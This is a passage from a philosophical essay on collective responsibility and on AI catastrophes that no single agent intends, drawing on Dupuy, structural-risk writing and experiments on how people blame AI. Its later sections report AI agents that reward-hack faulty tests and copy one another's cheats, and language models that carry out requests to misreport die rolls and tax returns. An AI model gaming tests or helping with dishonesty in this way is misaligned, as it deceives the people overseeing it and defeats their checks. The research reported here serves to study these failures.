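The example shows how misleading the fiction can be. About 51 per cent of the voters said yes and 49 per cent said no. The ballot paper offered no way to say yes with a warning. Commentators combined the two answers and attributed them to one wise person. We don't need such a person to explain who approved the treaty, because the thirteen million people who voted for it approved it together. Some theorists have tried to work out formally when a group can be responsible even though none of its members is, but a referendum is not an obvious case of this.

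The claim that the Chernobyl accident caused deaths requires the fiction even less, just as we can say that smoking causes deaths without imagining a collective smoker. Whether the claim about Chernobyl is true depends on whether the model is right.

Parfit dealt with voting more simply, by multiplying the small chance of changing the result by the large effect of doing so. Suppose that the better result would be worth 1,000 euros to each of the 57 million people then living in France, or 57 billion euros in all. Even with Dupuy's chance of one in a billion, a vote for it would be worth 57 euros to the country, which is enough to justify walking to the polling station. The chance is much higher than that in a close race, but in a hopelessly one-sided race it is so much lower that this reason for voting disappears.

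### Does one contribution make a difference?

The American philosopher Shelly Kagan tried to extend this kind of calculation to every case of collective harm in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). His main example is a shopper who buys a chicken from a large store. The butcher will not notice one sale, but suppose he orders another crate of twenty-five chickens each time he has sold twenty-five. The shopper doesn't know whether his purchase will trigger an order, so he has a one in twenty-five chance of causing twenty-five chickens to suffer, which averages to one chicken per purchase. If that suffering is worse than missing a chicken dinner, he should not buy the chicken.

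The harmless torturers look like a counterexample, because no turn of the switch seems to trigger anything. Kagan denied that such cases exist. If we ask the victim how he feels after every turn, he will say at first that he is comfortable and at the end that he is in agony. At some turn his answer must change, and Kagan argued that this turn must have made a perceptible difference. Since no torturer knows whether his own turn will make such a difference, each risks noticeably increasing the victim's pain.

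In a reply published the same year, the philosopher Julia Nefsky argued that this doesn't follow. The victim's answer may change at some turn even though he can't feel any difference between that setting and the one before. Someone looking along a row of cards painted in gradual shades from red to orange will stop calling them red at some point, though each card looks just like the next. If pain works like this, there may be no turn that makes the victim noticeably worse off, and so no risk that a torturer will make one.

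I think Nefsky is right about pain, but her objection does not apply to radiation. A person either gets a fatal cancer or does not, and the model directly gives the chance for each extra millisievert. Suppose an official approves a release of radioactive gas that gives a million people a hundredth of a millisievert each. If the model is right, there is a roughly even chance that the release kills no one, and some chance that it kills one or more people. The official needs Kagan's kind of calculation to weigh that risk.

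It works less well where the chance of triggering anything is unknown. Another philosopher, Mark Budolfson, objected to the chicken example on the grounds that real shops and farms keep spare stock and throw some of it away, so a single purchase may be much less likely to affect the next order than one would expect from the average. A shopper who knew this could not assume that his purchase was responsible for one chicken.

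Nefsky has since proposed a different answer for harms that come by degrees. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she argues that a person can help to bring something about even if it would have happened without him. Roughly, his act can help if the result might still fail to come about partly because too few people act in that way. A voter may therefore help to elect a candidate who wins by a million votes, and a torturer may help to cause pain although his own turn of the switch makes no difference that anyone can feel. This matches how most people talk about elections and charity collections, but it leaves open how much a person should give up to avoid helping to cause a harm that will be just as bad without him.

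## Whether people judge natural, human and machine-made harm alike

Dupuy expects natural and moral catastrophes to become harder to tell apart. This is partly a prediction about how people think, and psychologists can test it by describing similar harms with different causes to people. If people no longer separated the two kinds of evil, they should react to a famine in much the same way whether they are told that drought or war caused it.

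### Paying for damage and giving to victims

The cause of a harm affects how people judge it, though often only modestly. In *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, Kahneman, Ritov and colleagues (1993) asked people how much they would pay to prevent or repair harm to public health and the environment, some of it caused by humans and some by nature. People offered significantly more when the cause was human, "though the effect was not large". The average sums for the sixteen issues closely followed how important people thought each issue was, so they are probably a better guide to how strongly people felt than to what they would really have paid.

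Another survey asked 185 people, mostly American undergraduates, to imagine themselves as the victims of equally serious mishaps and compare them in ten pairs. Each pair had a mainly natural version and a mainly artificial one, such as the same burns from lightning or from a fallen power line. Over the ten pairs, 97 people showed a statistically significant preference for the natural versions, and nobody showed the opposite preference. A second group of 91 people tended to find the artificial version more outrageous in seven of the pairs.

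But the first group had no consistent view about which version was more unfair. The preference for natural mishaps also seemed to remain after the researchers allowed for outrage and responsibility, so some of it may have little to do with morality. Many people prefer natural foods to artificial ones even when the two are chemically identical.

People may be less willing to donate to disaster victims when humans are partly to blame for the disaster. *Donating to disaster victims* (Zagefka, Noor and colleagues, 2011) describes four studies of how a disaster's cause affects giving. In the first, 76 relatives of prospective university students read an invented news story about a storm that had flooded a tropical island and left it facing famine. In one version, the island's dams were well built, but the storm was unusually strong. In the other, the dams were weak because officials had stolen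 some of the money for them. On a scale from 1 to 7, average willingness to donate was 5.31 for the first version and 4.55 for the second.

The islanders had not stolen anything, so it seems odd to punish them for theft. Zagefka and her colleagues attribute the result to a need to believe that the world is just. People who feel this need look for a way to blame the victims, as Eliphaz blamed Job, and find one more easily when humans caused the disaster.

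Two further studies support this explanation. In one, researchers gave 115 students three pounds in coins, which they could keep or donate to famine victims. Students who read that war had caused the famine blamed the victims more than those who read that drought had caused it, and thought the victims were doing less to help themselves. Students with these beliefs tended to donate less. In the other study, 196 students read about villagers whose homes rebels had destroyed, and gave less if the villagers had supported a rival militia. The result about the dams may have a simpler explanation, that donors feared the same officials would steal their donations too.

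These findings are compatible with Kahneman's. People may pay more to repair damage that humans caused and still give less to victims they suspect of contributing to it.

Before the study of the dams, Zagefka and colleagues had asked 77 psychology students how far nature and human beings had each caused the island's disaster. In the version with good dams, nature scored 6.20 out of 7 and human beings 2.70. In the version with stolen money, the scores were 5.11 and 4.75. The students saw a larger human cause in the second version but still rated nature slightly higher, so they were not holding humanity responsible for everything, which is what Dupuy fears people do.

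### Outrage at algorithms

A machine that does harm is a harder case, because people made it but it has no obvious motives. Amazon once developed a program to screen job applicants, which marked them down if they mentioned a women's chess club or a women's college. The company scrapped the program and said it had never used it. In 2022 Bigman, Wilson and colleagues published eight studies based on such cases in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*.

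In the first study, 240 Americans read about either a personnel specialist or an algorithm that rated job applications and discriminated against women. They judged the algorithm less prejudiced than the specialist. In the later studies, people were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and less inclined to hold the company legally liable. Employees of Norwegian technology firms reacted the same way, even those who said they knew a lot about AI. People also gave companies less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when employees did.

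This is some of the best experimental evidence for Dupuy, because people reacted to a wrong done through a machine a little as they might react to bad luck. But they reacted this way because they saw no prejudice behind it, so intention still mattered to them. They were more outraged if the programmers were men at a company known for sexism. Their leniency towards the company is harder to justify, since an employer who buys a screening program can test it before using it.

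The explanation is also in some doubt. At a 2022 conference, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson reported in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* that 1,252 participants across four studies attributed more sexism to an algorithm than to a person for the same discriminatory act. Bigman had worked on both sets of studies, so the disagreement is not simply between rival laboratories.

### Sharing the blame between people and AI

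Newer AI systems can choose how to carry out a task, and this changes whom people blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used a story about an AI system that hacks into bank accounts. In one version, the user tells it to make money by hacking. In another, the user only tells it to make money, and the AI chooses to hack. In a third, the AI also chooses the goal, as a way to gain influence. Between 50 and 60 British and American participants read each version and rated how much the user and the AI were each to blame, from 0 to 100.

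When the user had ordered the hacking, the average was 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the AI had chosen to hack, the averages were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made almost no difference.

The researchers then swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack. Participants rated the person's blame at 94, about 20 points higher than they had rated an AI's for the same choice. So they treated the AI as something between a tool and a person.

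Carro and Lagnado also added the company that had developed the AI. In one version the company had tested the system, learned that it could attack banks and released it anyway, and in another it had skipped the tests. Participants rated the company at roughly 80 out of 100 as a cause in both versions. It had not intended the hack, so they evidently did not require an intention to harm before holding someone responsible. Adding the company lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

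A court cannot make an AI pay, so jurors who would like to blame it have to assign that blame to another party. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases, such as one in which an AI system deletes a business's data. Participants assigned percentages of the fault to the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the AI itself. About 36 per cent of them put some fault on the AI in at least one case. One participant gave it 65 per cent because it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first".

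The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again without the AI. Three participants had first given the victim 10 per cent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. One of them moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another finished with 25 for the victim, 30 for the company and 45 for the user.

Jurors divided the fault a second time with the AI excluded. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim, the user or both. Much of this is arithmetic, because removing the AI raises everyone else's percentage even if a juror's opinion of them stays the same. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues found a shift towards the victim or the user in 26 of 95 judgements. Some of these jurors may have changed their minds anyway, and the study had no comparison group that divided the fault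 twice with the AI still included.

Even a small shift of blame onto victims can cost them all compensation in the few American states that still apply contributory negligence, a rule that denies damages to anyone partly at fault for their own injury.

### Moral crumple zones

People may also shift blame from a machine to its operator. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, even though the operator may have had little control over the machine.

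One of Elish's examples is the accident at Three Mile Island, where the control room misled the operators about the water in the reactor. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission later found systemic problems at the plant but still wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) extends the idea to the operators at Chernobyl, and to a nurse who takes the blame for failing to catch a medical chatbot's dangerous advice.

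Elish also discusses a self-driving Uber car that killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators had found that she was looking at her phone for much of the journey, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had designed a job in which someone watched a car drive itself for hours, and it is fair to ask why only the driver was charged.

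Elish chose accidents in which operators took much of the blame, so her cases cannot show how often this happens. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing it in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. In four studies, about 1,800 people read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. One member was always human, and the other was either human or an AI. The team had made a mistake, such as rejecting qualified applicants from a protected group, and the story didn't indicate which member was at fault.

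Participants held the human member more responsible when the other member was an AI, by 7 to 14 points out of 100. They did so even when they had to imagine themselves as that human member, although people usually prefer to blame someone else. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to participants' belief that the AI had less freedom to decide. The result is fairly consistent, but the researchers did not register their predictions in advance, and all four studies used the same kind of bank.

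This seems to contradict the experiment on hacking, in which people mostly blamed the AI once it had chosen the crime. The results probably differ because participants in that experiment knew who had made the choice. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026), about 300 people read about a legal decision in which an AI played a small, moderate or large part. As its part grew, the average responsibility they assigned to the human decision-maker fell from 5.56 to 3.87 out of 7, and the average they assigned to the AI rose from 1.99 to 4.76. People seem to hold the human responsible when they are unsure who decided, and the AI when they learn that it did most of the deciding.

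*The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025) notes that people generally blame artificial agents less than humans, but often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents. It adds that people may answer differently when asked about two parties at once, because this invites them to compare the two.

In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 participants acted as operators, supervising a simulated drone through ten emergencies while an AI system limited their responses to six, four, two or one. The result was close to what Elish feared, since participants with one option had no choice, yet they held neither the AI nor its developer more responsible than participants with six options did.

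### Cheating through a machine

Machines may also change what people are willing to do. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave Americans a chance to cheat. Participants watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point they reported, so they could make more money by reporting higher numbers than they saw. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to report for them. The kind of instruction made a very large difference to how much cheating occurred.

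| Kind of instruction | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reported each roll in person | About 95% |
| Rules | Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of past reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

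The first experiment had 597 participants. In a second, with 801, people could choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and their results were almost the same.

The figure for the dial needs some caution because Köbis and colleagues counted only one of its seven settings as honest. Someone who turned it at random would have looked honest about 14 per cent of the time. But their main findings also held when they compared the numbers that participants or their machines reported.

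Someone who writes a rule to report a six after rolling a one has to state the lie explicitly, while someone using the dial can ask for profit and let the machine misreport the roll. On a very small scale, this supports Anders's view that machines weaken people's inhibitions. The cheats are still to blame, because they could guess what the machine would do. When the researchers showed the sets of examples to a separate group, most people correctly predicted how the machine would behave. The dishonesty was foreseen, in the sense used for larger harms, and the vague instruction only made it easier to deny.

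In a later experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, some for other people and some for AI language models. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, with no clear evidence that participants asked machines for more of it than people. When the researchers replaced the die with a tax return, the difference was small. On average, participants wanted machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and people 85 per cent.

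The human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The four language models carried out about 95 per cent of such requests with the die and about 60 per cent with the tax return. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the exact figures are out of date. An explicit ban at the end of the user's instructions reduced the cheating most.

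When a dishonest plan needs many people, each of them can refuse. Arendt insisted that some people under the Nazis had refused, and more than half of the human agents in this experiment refused over a few cents. Anyone who can use an obedient machine instead doesn't have to worry about refusal.

### Catastrophes too large to imagine

Most participants in these experiments judged fairly small harms, such as a hacked bank account or an unfair loan decision. Dupuy could accept every result and reply that he was writing about crimes so large that people lose the ability to judge them.

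The remaining study by Zagefka and her colleagues comes closest to that scale, because it used real disasters. In 2005 they gave 219 British students a questionnaire about either the Indian Ocean tsunami or the killing in Darfur, in western Sudan. Of the students who answered the question about the cause, 103 out of 109 thought the tsunami was mainly natural, and 105 out of 107 thought people had mainly caused the disaster in Darfur. The question was easy, though, because the questionnaire had just told them that people in Darfur had died "at the hand of a rival ethnic group". The students were also judging from thousands of miles away. The surveys of people who lived through Hiroshima are much better evidence of what survivors think.

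Climate change is a catastrophe of the kind Dupuy has in mind, and people's feelings about it seem out of proportion. In one comparison of hazards, people dreaded it about as much as cars or electric power, and less than fog, although they found it as unfamiliar as terrorism. They dreaded nearly every natural hazard more than any technology, including nuclear power. These results fit Anders's view that our feelings fall behind what we do. But dread is different from blame, and someone who doesn't fear climate change may still blame an oil company for it.

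A more direct test would describe the same crime and culprit to several groups of people and vary only the number of deaths, from ten to a hundred thousand. If Dupuy is right, the groups given the highest death tolls should talk less about the culprit and more about blind causes. The test would put people in a position like that of officials who plan a bombing or license a reactor, who also see the deaths as a number on a page. It would not reproduce what victims live through, and Dupuy might object to it for that reason.

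## AI catastrophe without an intending agent: structural and diffuse risk

In *Existe-t-il encore des catastrophes naturelles*, his 2005 essay on Hurricane Katrina, Dupuy lists technologies that escape their designers' control among the catastrophes he expects, along with global warming, weapons of mass destruction in the hands of terrorists or states, and wars that start in panic. He says their form hardly matters to a philosopher, because they all have the same source, pride. After Hiroshima, Oppenheimer said that physicists had known sin. According to Dupuy, Oppenheimer later explained that he meant pride, since physicists had given people enough power to set themselves up as judges of good and evil.

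Dupuy's list includes both intended and unintended harm. Pride may well play a part in all these cases, but a terrorist who sets off a bomb wants people to die, unlike an engineer who loses control of a machine.

In the essay, Dupuy also replies to Nick Bostrom's parable of ageing as a daily tsunami. Nine years later Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), one of the best-known warnings that people may lose control of the machines they build. Dupuy shares that fear but does not trust technology to rescue us from its own consequences, whereas Bostrom treats controlling machines largely as a problem that somebody might solve in time.

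### Grinbaum on machines and evil

Alexei Grinbaum, a physicist and philosopher who had written about nanotechnology with Dupuy, applied similar ideas to AI. Both men draw on the French anthropologist René Girard. Grinbaum's Paris lecture *Délivrer l'ordinateur du mal* ("Delivering the computer from evil", 2017) compares a learning machine to an informer. The comparison comes from an ancient life of the holy man Apollonius, who meets prisoners in Rome held for crimes they might commit. One of them has inherited a fortune, and informers have reasoned that he could fund a plot against the emperor. A learning machine similarly finds a correlation in past data and applies it to one person, and often cannot produce a reason for the result.

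Grinbaum adds that in the Bible "satan" first named a function, that of the accuser. A machine can perform this function without malice because it uses the words "good" and "evil" without understanding them. Anders's phrase about murderers without wickedness fits such a machine better than it fits Eichmann.

Grinbaum's remedy comes from the Talmud. Joshua asks God which of the Israelites has stolen forbidden goods, and God replies, "Am I an informer?" and tells him to cast lots. Grinbaum wants a machine to draw lots when it faces a terrible choice, such as which of two groups of pedestrians to hit, so that nobody mistakes its output for a moral judgement. In *Randomness*, an interview published by Orange, he says the choice need not be truly random as long as users believe it is.

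A lottery might keep the machine out of moral judgement, but a person would still have decided to install the lottery and selected its possible outcomes. If users wrongly believed the choice was random, they would be less likely to ask who had made that decision.

The summary of Grinbaum's *Les robots et le mal* (2019) ("Robots and evil") starts from the fatal Uber crash in Arizona and the question of who was responsible. Drawing lots would not have saved the woman who died. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) reports that the car detected her early enough for its emergency brakes to prevent the crash, but Uber's engineers had switched them off. They feared that oversensitive brakes would make the car look bad beside its competitors and wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

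Most writers on AI risk seem to have reached ideas like Dupuy's without him. The computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell trace worries about dangerous machines back to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863. Elsewhere, Critch names forerunners including Charles Perrow and the blogger Scott Alexander, who imagined an economy that runs without people. Dupuy appears in neither account. These writers started from competition and accidents, not from theodicy as Dupuy did.

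### Structural risk

When Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe wrote their essay, analysts usually divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Faking a video to trick someone is misuse, and a self-driving car misreading the road is an accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this division focused attention on the last step before the harm and the person or system involved in it. They added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the situation so that even competent, well-meaning people make dangerous choices.

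Their historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one view, the interlocking timetables of Europe's railways forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, so that states acting mainly in self-defence went to war. Historians still argue about how much the timetables mattered. The trains ran as their builders intended, and nobody misused them. AI could have a similar effect if it helped one country find another's hidden missile submarines. The second country might then fear losing its power to retaliate, and so strike first in a crisis. AI would have made the war more likely even if nobody used it in the fighting.

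Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer a rough test for whether a risk is structural. Changing the behaviour of one criminal or one engineer would greatly reduce the danger from misuse or an accident, but would leave a structural danger much as it was. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

The test helps decide what to change, but it cannot show that nobody is to blame. If one member of a firing squad of ten refuses to shoot, the prisoner still dies, and the other nine have still killed him.

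The test also does not produce clear-cut categories. The Uber crash was an accident, but the engineers' fear for their jobs was a structural cause of it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* considers reserving the term "structural risk" for risks in which such causes are especially important, but warns that this category would have vague boundaries. It is safer to use "structural" to describe a kind of cause, which can be present in almost any disaster.

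### No one uniquely accountable

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify large-scale harms from AI by first asking whether one unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If not, the harm belongs to their first type, "diffusion of responsibility". If so, they then ask what the group expected and wanted.

Their other five types match the distinction between unforeseen, foreseen and intended harm quite closely. In the first two, the harm is unforeseen because a technology has a bigger or worse effect than its creators expected. In the third, which Critch and Russell call wilful indifference, the creators expect the harm but go ahead for profit or influence. In the last two, criminals or states intend the harm.

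For the first type, however, they never ask what the scattered creators expected, so it may include a hundred companies that each know what they are doing together. "No one uniquely accountable" means only that no single party is mainly accountable, and many people may still be partly accountable.

One of their examples is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and the American stock market lost over a trillion dollars in minutes. People were able to reverse the damage. American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders that had contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders. But he had used the same trick on many other days without causing a crash, so his offence explains only a small part of what happened.

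Critch and Russell also imagine a free program that predicts whether someone will soon be arrested. Employers use it to reject job applicants who share traits with past offenders. Some of those applicants cannot find work and steal to live, and the police use the same program to decide whom to investigate. The arrests then seem to confirm the predictions. This is very close to Grinbaum's machine as informer, except that the accusation helps make itself true. Each employer avoids a small risk, and none creates the cycle alone.

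This kind of harm can be hard for any one person to notice. Critch and Russell compare it to lead in food, which damages people's minds slowly, in amounts nobody can detect in a single meal. Food regulators test products for lead on everyone's behalf, and Critch and Russell want a similar body to monitor how interacting algorithms affect society.

### Processes that continue whoever drops out

Critch had worked out part of this argument in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. His example of such a process is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep walking and he hurries to catch up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still gets there. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave the group.

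Critch thinks competition could lead humanity to disaster in the same way. In his story of the "production web", companies buy software that helps managers, then let it replace them. Companies that keep their managers fall behind. The automated companies in mining, building, transport and manufacturing come to trade mostly with one another and no longer need people. They supply cheap goods for years, so nobody can easily show that they are doing harm, but eventually they use up farmland, water and oxygen. In another version engineers lose their jobs first, and in a third banks automate to avoid being left behind. All three versions end the same way because competition rewards whoever automates next.

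A sceptic may wonder why a company would end up destroying its owners if its software really served them. In the story, the companies have opaque goals that nobody chose, which partly avoids this difficulty. But software that does what its owners ask can still leave them all worse off, as a smaller example shows.

Suppose ten freight companies use AI to price and book deliveries, and each spends €2 million a year on people to check the contracts. The software is good, but unchecked contracts sometimes set off a chain of cancelled deliveries across the market. Each company that automates its checking adds €500,000 a year to the expected losses of all ten companies, including its own. Automating therefore leaves a company €1.5 million a year better off, whatever the other nine do. But if all ten automate, each saves €2 million and adds €5 million in expected losses, which leaves it €3 million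 a year worse off than when people did the checking.

All ten managers have calculated correctly, and the software has done what they wanted. If one of them keeps his staff, the losses fall only from €5 million to €4.5 million per company, and he has higher costs than his rivals. He may then lose his customers to them, and even this small reduction would disappear. Yet all ten would gain from a binding rule that made everyone keep checking. But they might agree on a rule that is too weak, because they would count only their own losses and not those of shops waiting for deliveries.

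The example also shows that a structural harm can still have authors, and that each one's share of it can be measured. Each manager who automates to save his company €2 million costs the other nine companies €4.5 million. If he knows the figures, he foresees this harm, although he does not want it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They begin by claiming that economies, states and cultures now give people much of what they want, but that nothing guarantees this will continue. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems depend on their work. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Someone can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want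 to be paid, and because he has been paid for his own work.

If AI does most work better and more cheaply than people, they lose much of the influence they have because their work is needed. Their wages shrink, and companies have less reason to make what they need. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which often depend less on their people's consent. Even dictators have needed soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated army might not refuse.

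They make a similar argument about culture. A belief that ruined the communities that held it used to die out with them. If AI systems can also spread beliefs, a harmful one could survive without any living followers.

They also argue that failures in one area will spread to others. Companies that grow rich from AI can pay for lobbying against laws that would restrain them. Remedies can also backfire. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, people will depend on the state instead of employers, and the state will no longer need their taxes. In the end, people cannot command resources or influence events, and in the worst case they cannot feed themselves.

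According to Kulveit and colleagues, none of this requires "a deliberate scheme or power-grab by AI systems". It could happen even if every system did what its users asked. Companies want profits, governments fear falling behind their rivals, and lonely people want companionship. These motives are ordinary, and some are good, which makes this perhaps the purest modern example of the catastrophe Dupuy describes.

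The weakest step in the argument is the inference that people who lose their economic usefulness will also lose their power. Most pensioners no longer work, but they own property and vote, and few politicians dare to ignore them. Norway became rich from oil and remained democratic, though it was already a democracy when it found the oil. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in countries that still need workers, and that nobody has yet seen a society that needs none. That is a fair reply, but the lack of a precedent also means there is little direct evidence for their forecast.

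In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out politics. He criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes many smaller harms from AI slowly weakening society until it collapses. He says that in both accounts, developments reinforce one another and hardly anyone offers meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects conflict and organised resistance. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it.

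Jedlička is right that people will react, but Kulveit and colleagues ignore this less than he claims. They ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that the same pressures would weaken the governments and movements people would need to do so. Whether that answer is right depends on how fast people lose influence compared with how fast they organise.

Jedlička also points out that a forecast can change what happens. Customers who believe their bank will fail may ruin it by withdrawing their money. Dupuy, by contrast, announces a catastrophe in the hope that people will prevent it. Forecasts about AI may lead voters to demand limits, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that they may also discourage companies and students from investing in human skills, which would make automation more likely.

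### Whom the experts hold responsible

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading the others' reasons. The experts rated 24 risks, including competition that pushes developers to release unsafe systems. They gave that risk a 17 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, by 2030, or 7 per cent if companies and governments took practical measures.

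For nearly every risk, the experts rated users and the general public as highly or extremely vulnerable. But they assigned most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and at most a moderate share to the public. One expert wrote that the people affected "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

This result is a reason to use the word "diffuse" carefully. Harm may be so widespread that nobody can list its victims, as at Chernobyl, even when a fairly small number of organisations could prevent it.

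However, Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability to act and causal influence, so the survey did not measure blame. A government may score highly because it could pass a law, even if it did nothing to create the danger. The experts also rated kinds of organisation rather than particular companies, and those who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI.

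Saeri and colleagues explain why the organisations the experts named may fail to act. A developer that slows down bears all the disadvantages, while everyone shares the benefit. Competition may also lead developers to press governments for weaker rules, so that developers and governments fail together. Sharing responsibility among more organisations could add protection, but they warn that it could also produce an "accountability sink", in which everyone is partly responsible and no one acts.

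### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

Experts can only estimate how competition will affect people, but researchers can directly watch groups of AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little human direction. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. He gave them programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that tricked the test, which the instructions forbade.

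Seven per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before the record held anything to copy. Vaid found that the extra cheating came from telling teams, in a single sentence, that any code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When agents saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of them cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

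Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to trick the test. Warnings worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after an honest agent had posted a warning, and 2 after a second warning.

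Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. He planted one cheater in each network and labelled no work as accepted. When honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But when the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

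These results support Zwetsloot and Dafoe, because the same model behaved very differently when its situation changed. They support Critch less clearly. The processes he describes continue whichever agent takes part, but the choice of agent can matter a great deal. One of Vaid's six commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test all 84 times. Another team had found an earlier Claude model more willing to copy cheats than one of OpenAI's, so no company's models are reliably immune.

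All of Vaid's experiments involved programming, and in most of them he planted the first cheat. In a Google DeepMind simulation described in the newsletter Import AI (2026), the cheating started without a planted example. A hundred agents were working on 71 open research problems and had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get credit for the other 34. Some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure.

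Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that found a message board with tips for cheating. They probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the tips may have encouraged their cheating without starting it.

Nobody wanted the agents to cheat in any of these cases, but people wrote the faulty test and the sentence about acceptance. Now that Vaid has published his results, a company that lets its agents share unchecked work can foresee what may happen.

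### Does structural language excuse the companies?

Publishing a forecast changes the moral position of the people it describes. Before 2025, a company that replaced its staff with AI could plausibly say that nobody had told it where this might lead, but it can hardly say so now. The developers are also easy to identify, and some make such forecasts themselves. The Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects AI agents to take over some institutions completely where they are faster or cheaper, and calls this course "easy to imagine and hard to slow".

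Anders would probably have called it criminal negligence to know this and carry on as before. The phrase "hard to slow" may also remind a critic of Japan's wartime leaders, who told the Tokyo tribunal that events had carried them along. Unlike those leaders, Anthropic is at least studying the problem and saying so in public. But it also helps set the pace of AI development, so it cannot fairly describe that pace as a natural event.

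The word "structural" can have the same effect. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says that even "accident" leaves room for blame, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Someone who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to prefer "structural".

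Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant it to draw attention to remedies that punishment leaves out, not to excuse anyone. If a court fined one of the ten freight managers, the other nine would still gain by automating, and so would his successor. Critch also says that the same disaster can be blamed both on many agents and on competition. Remedies could therefore include making each agent care more about people and reducing the competitive pressure on all of them.

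So blame alone may change little, but it can be part of a rule that changes incentives. If each freight company had to pay the other nine for the losses it caused them, automating would cost it €5 million and save it €2 million, so no sensible manager would do it. It would still matter who did what, because the payment would depend on showing which company had caused which losses.

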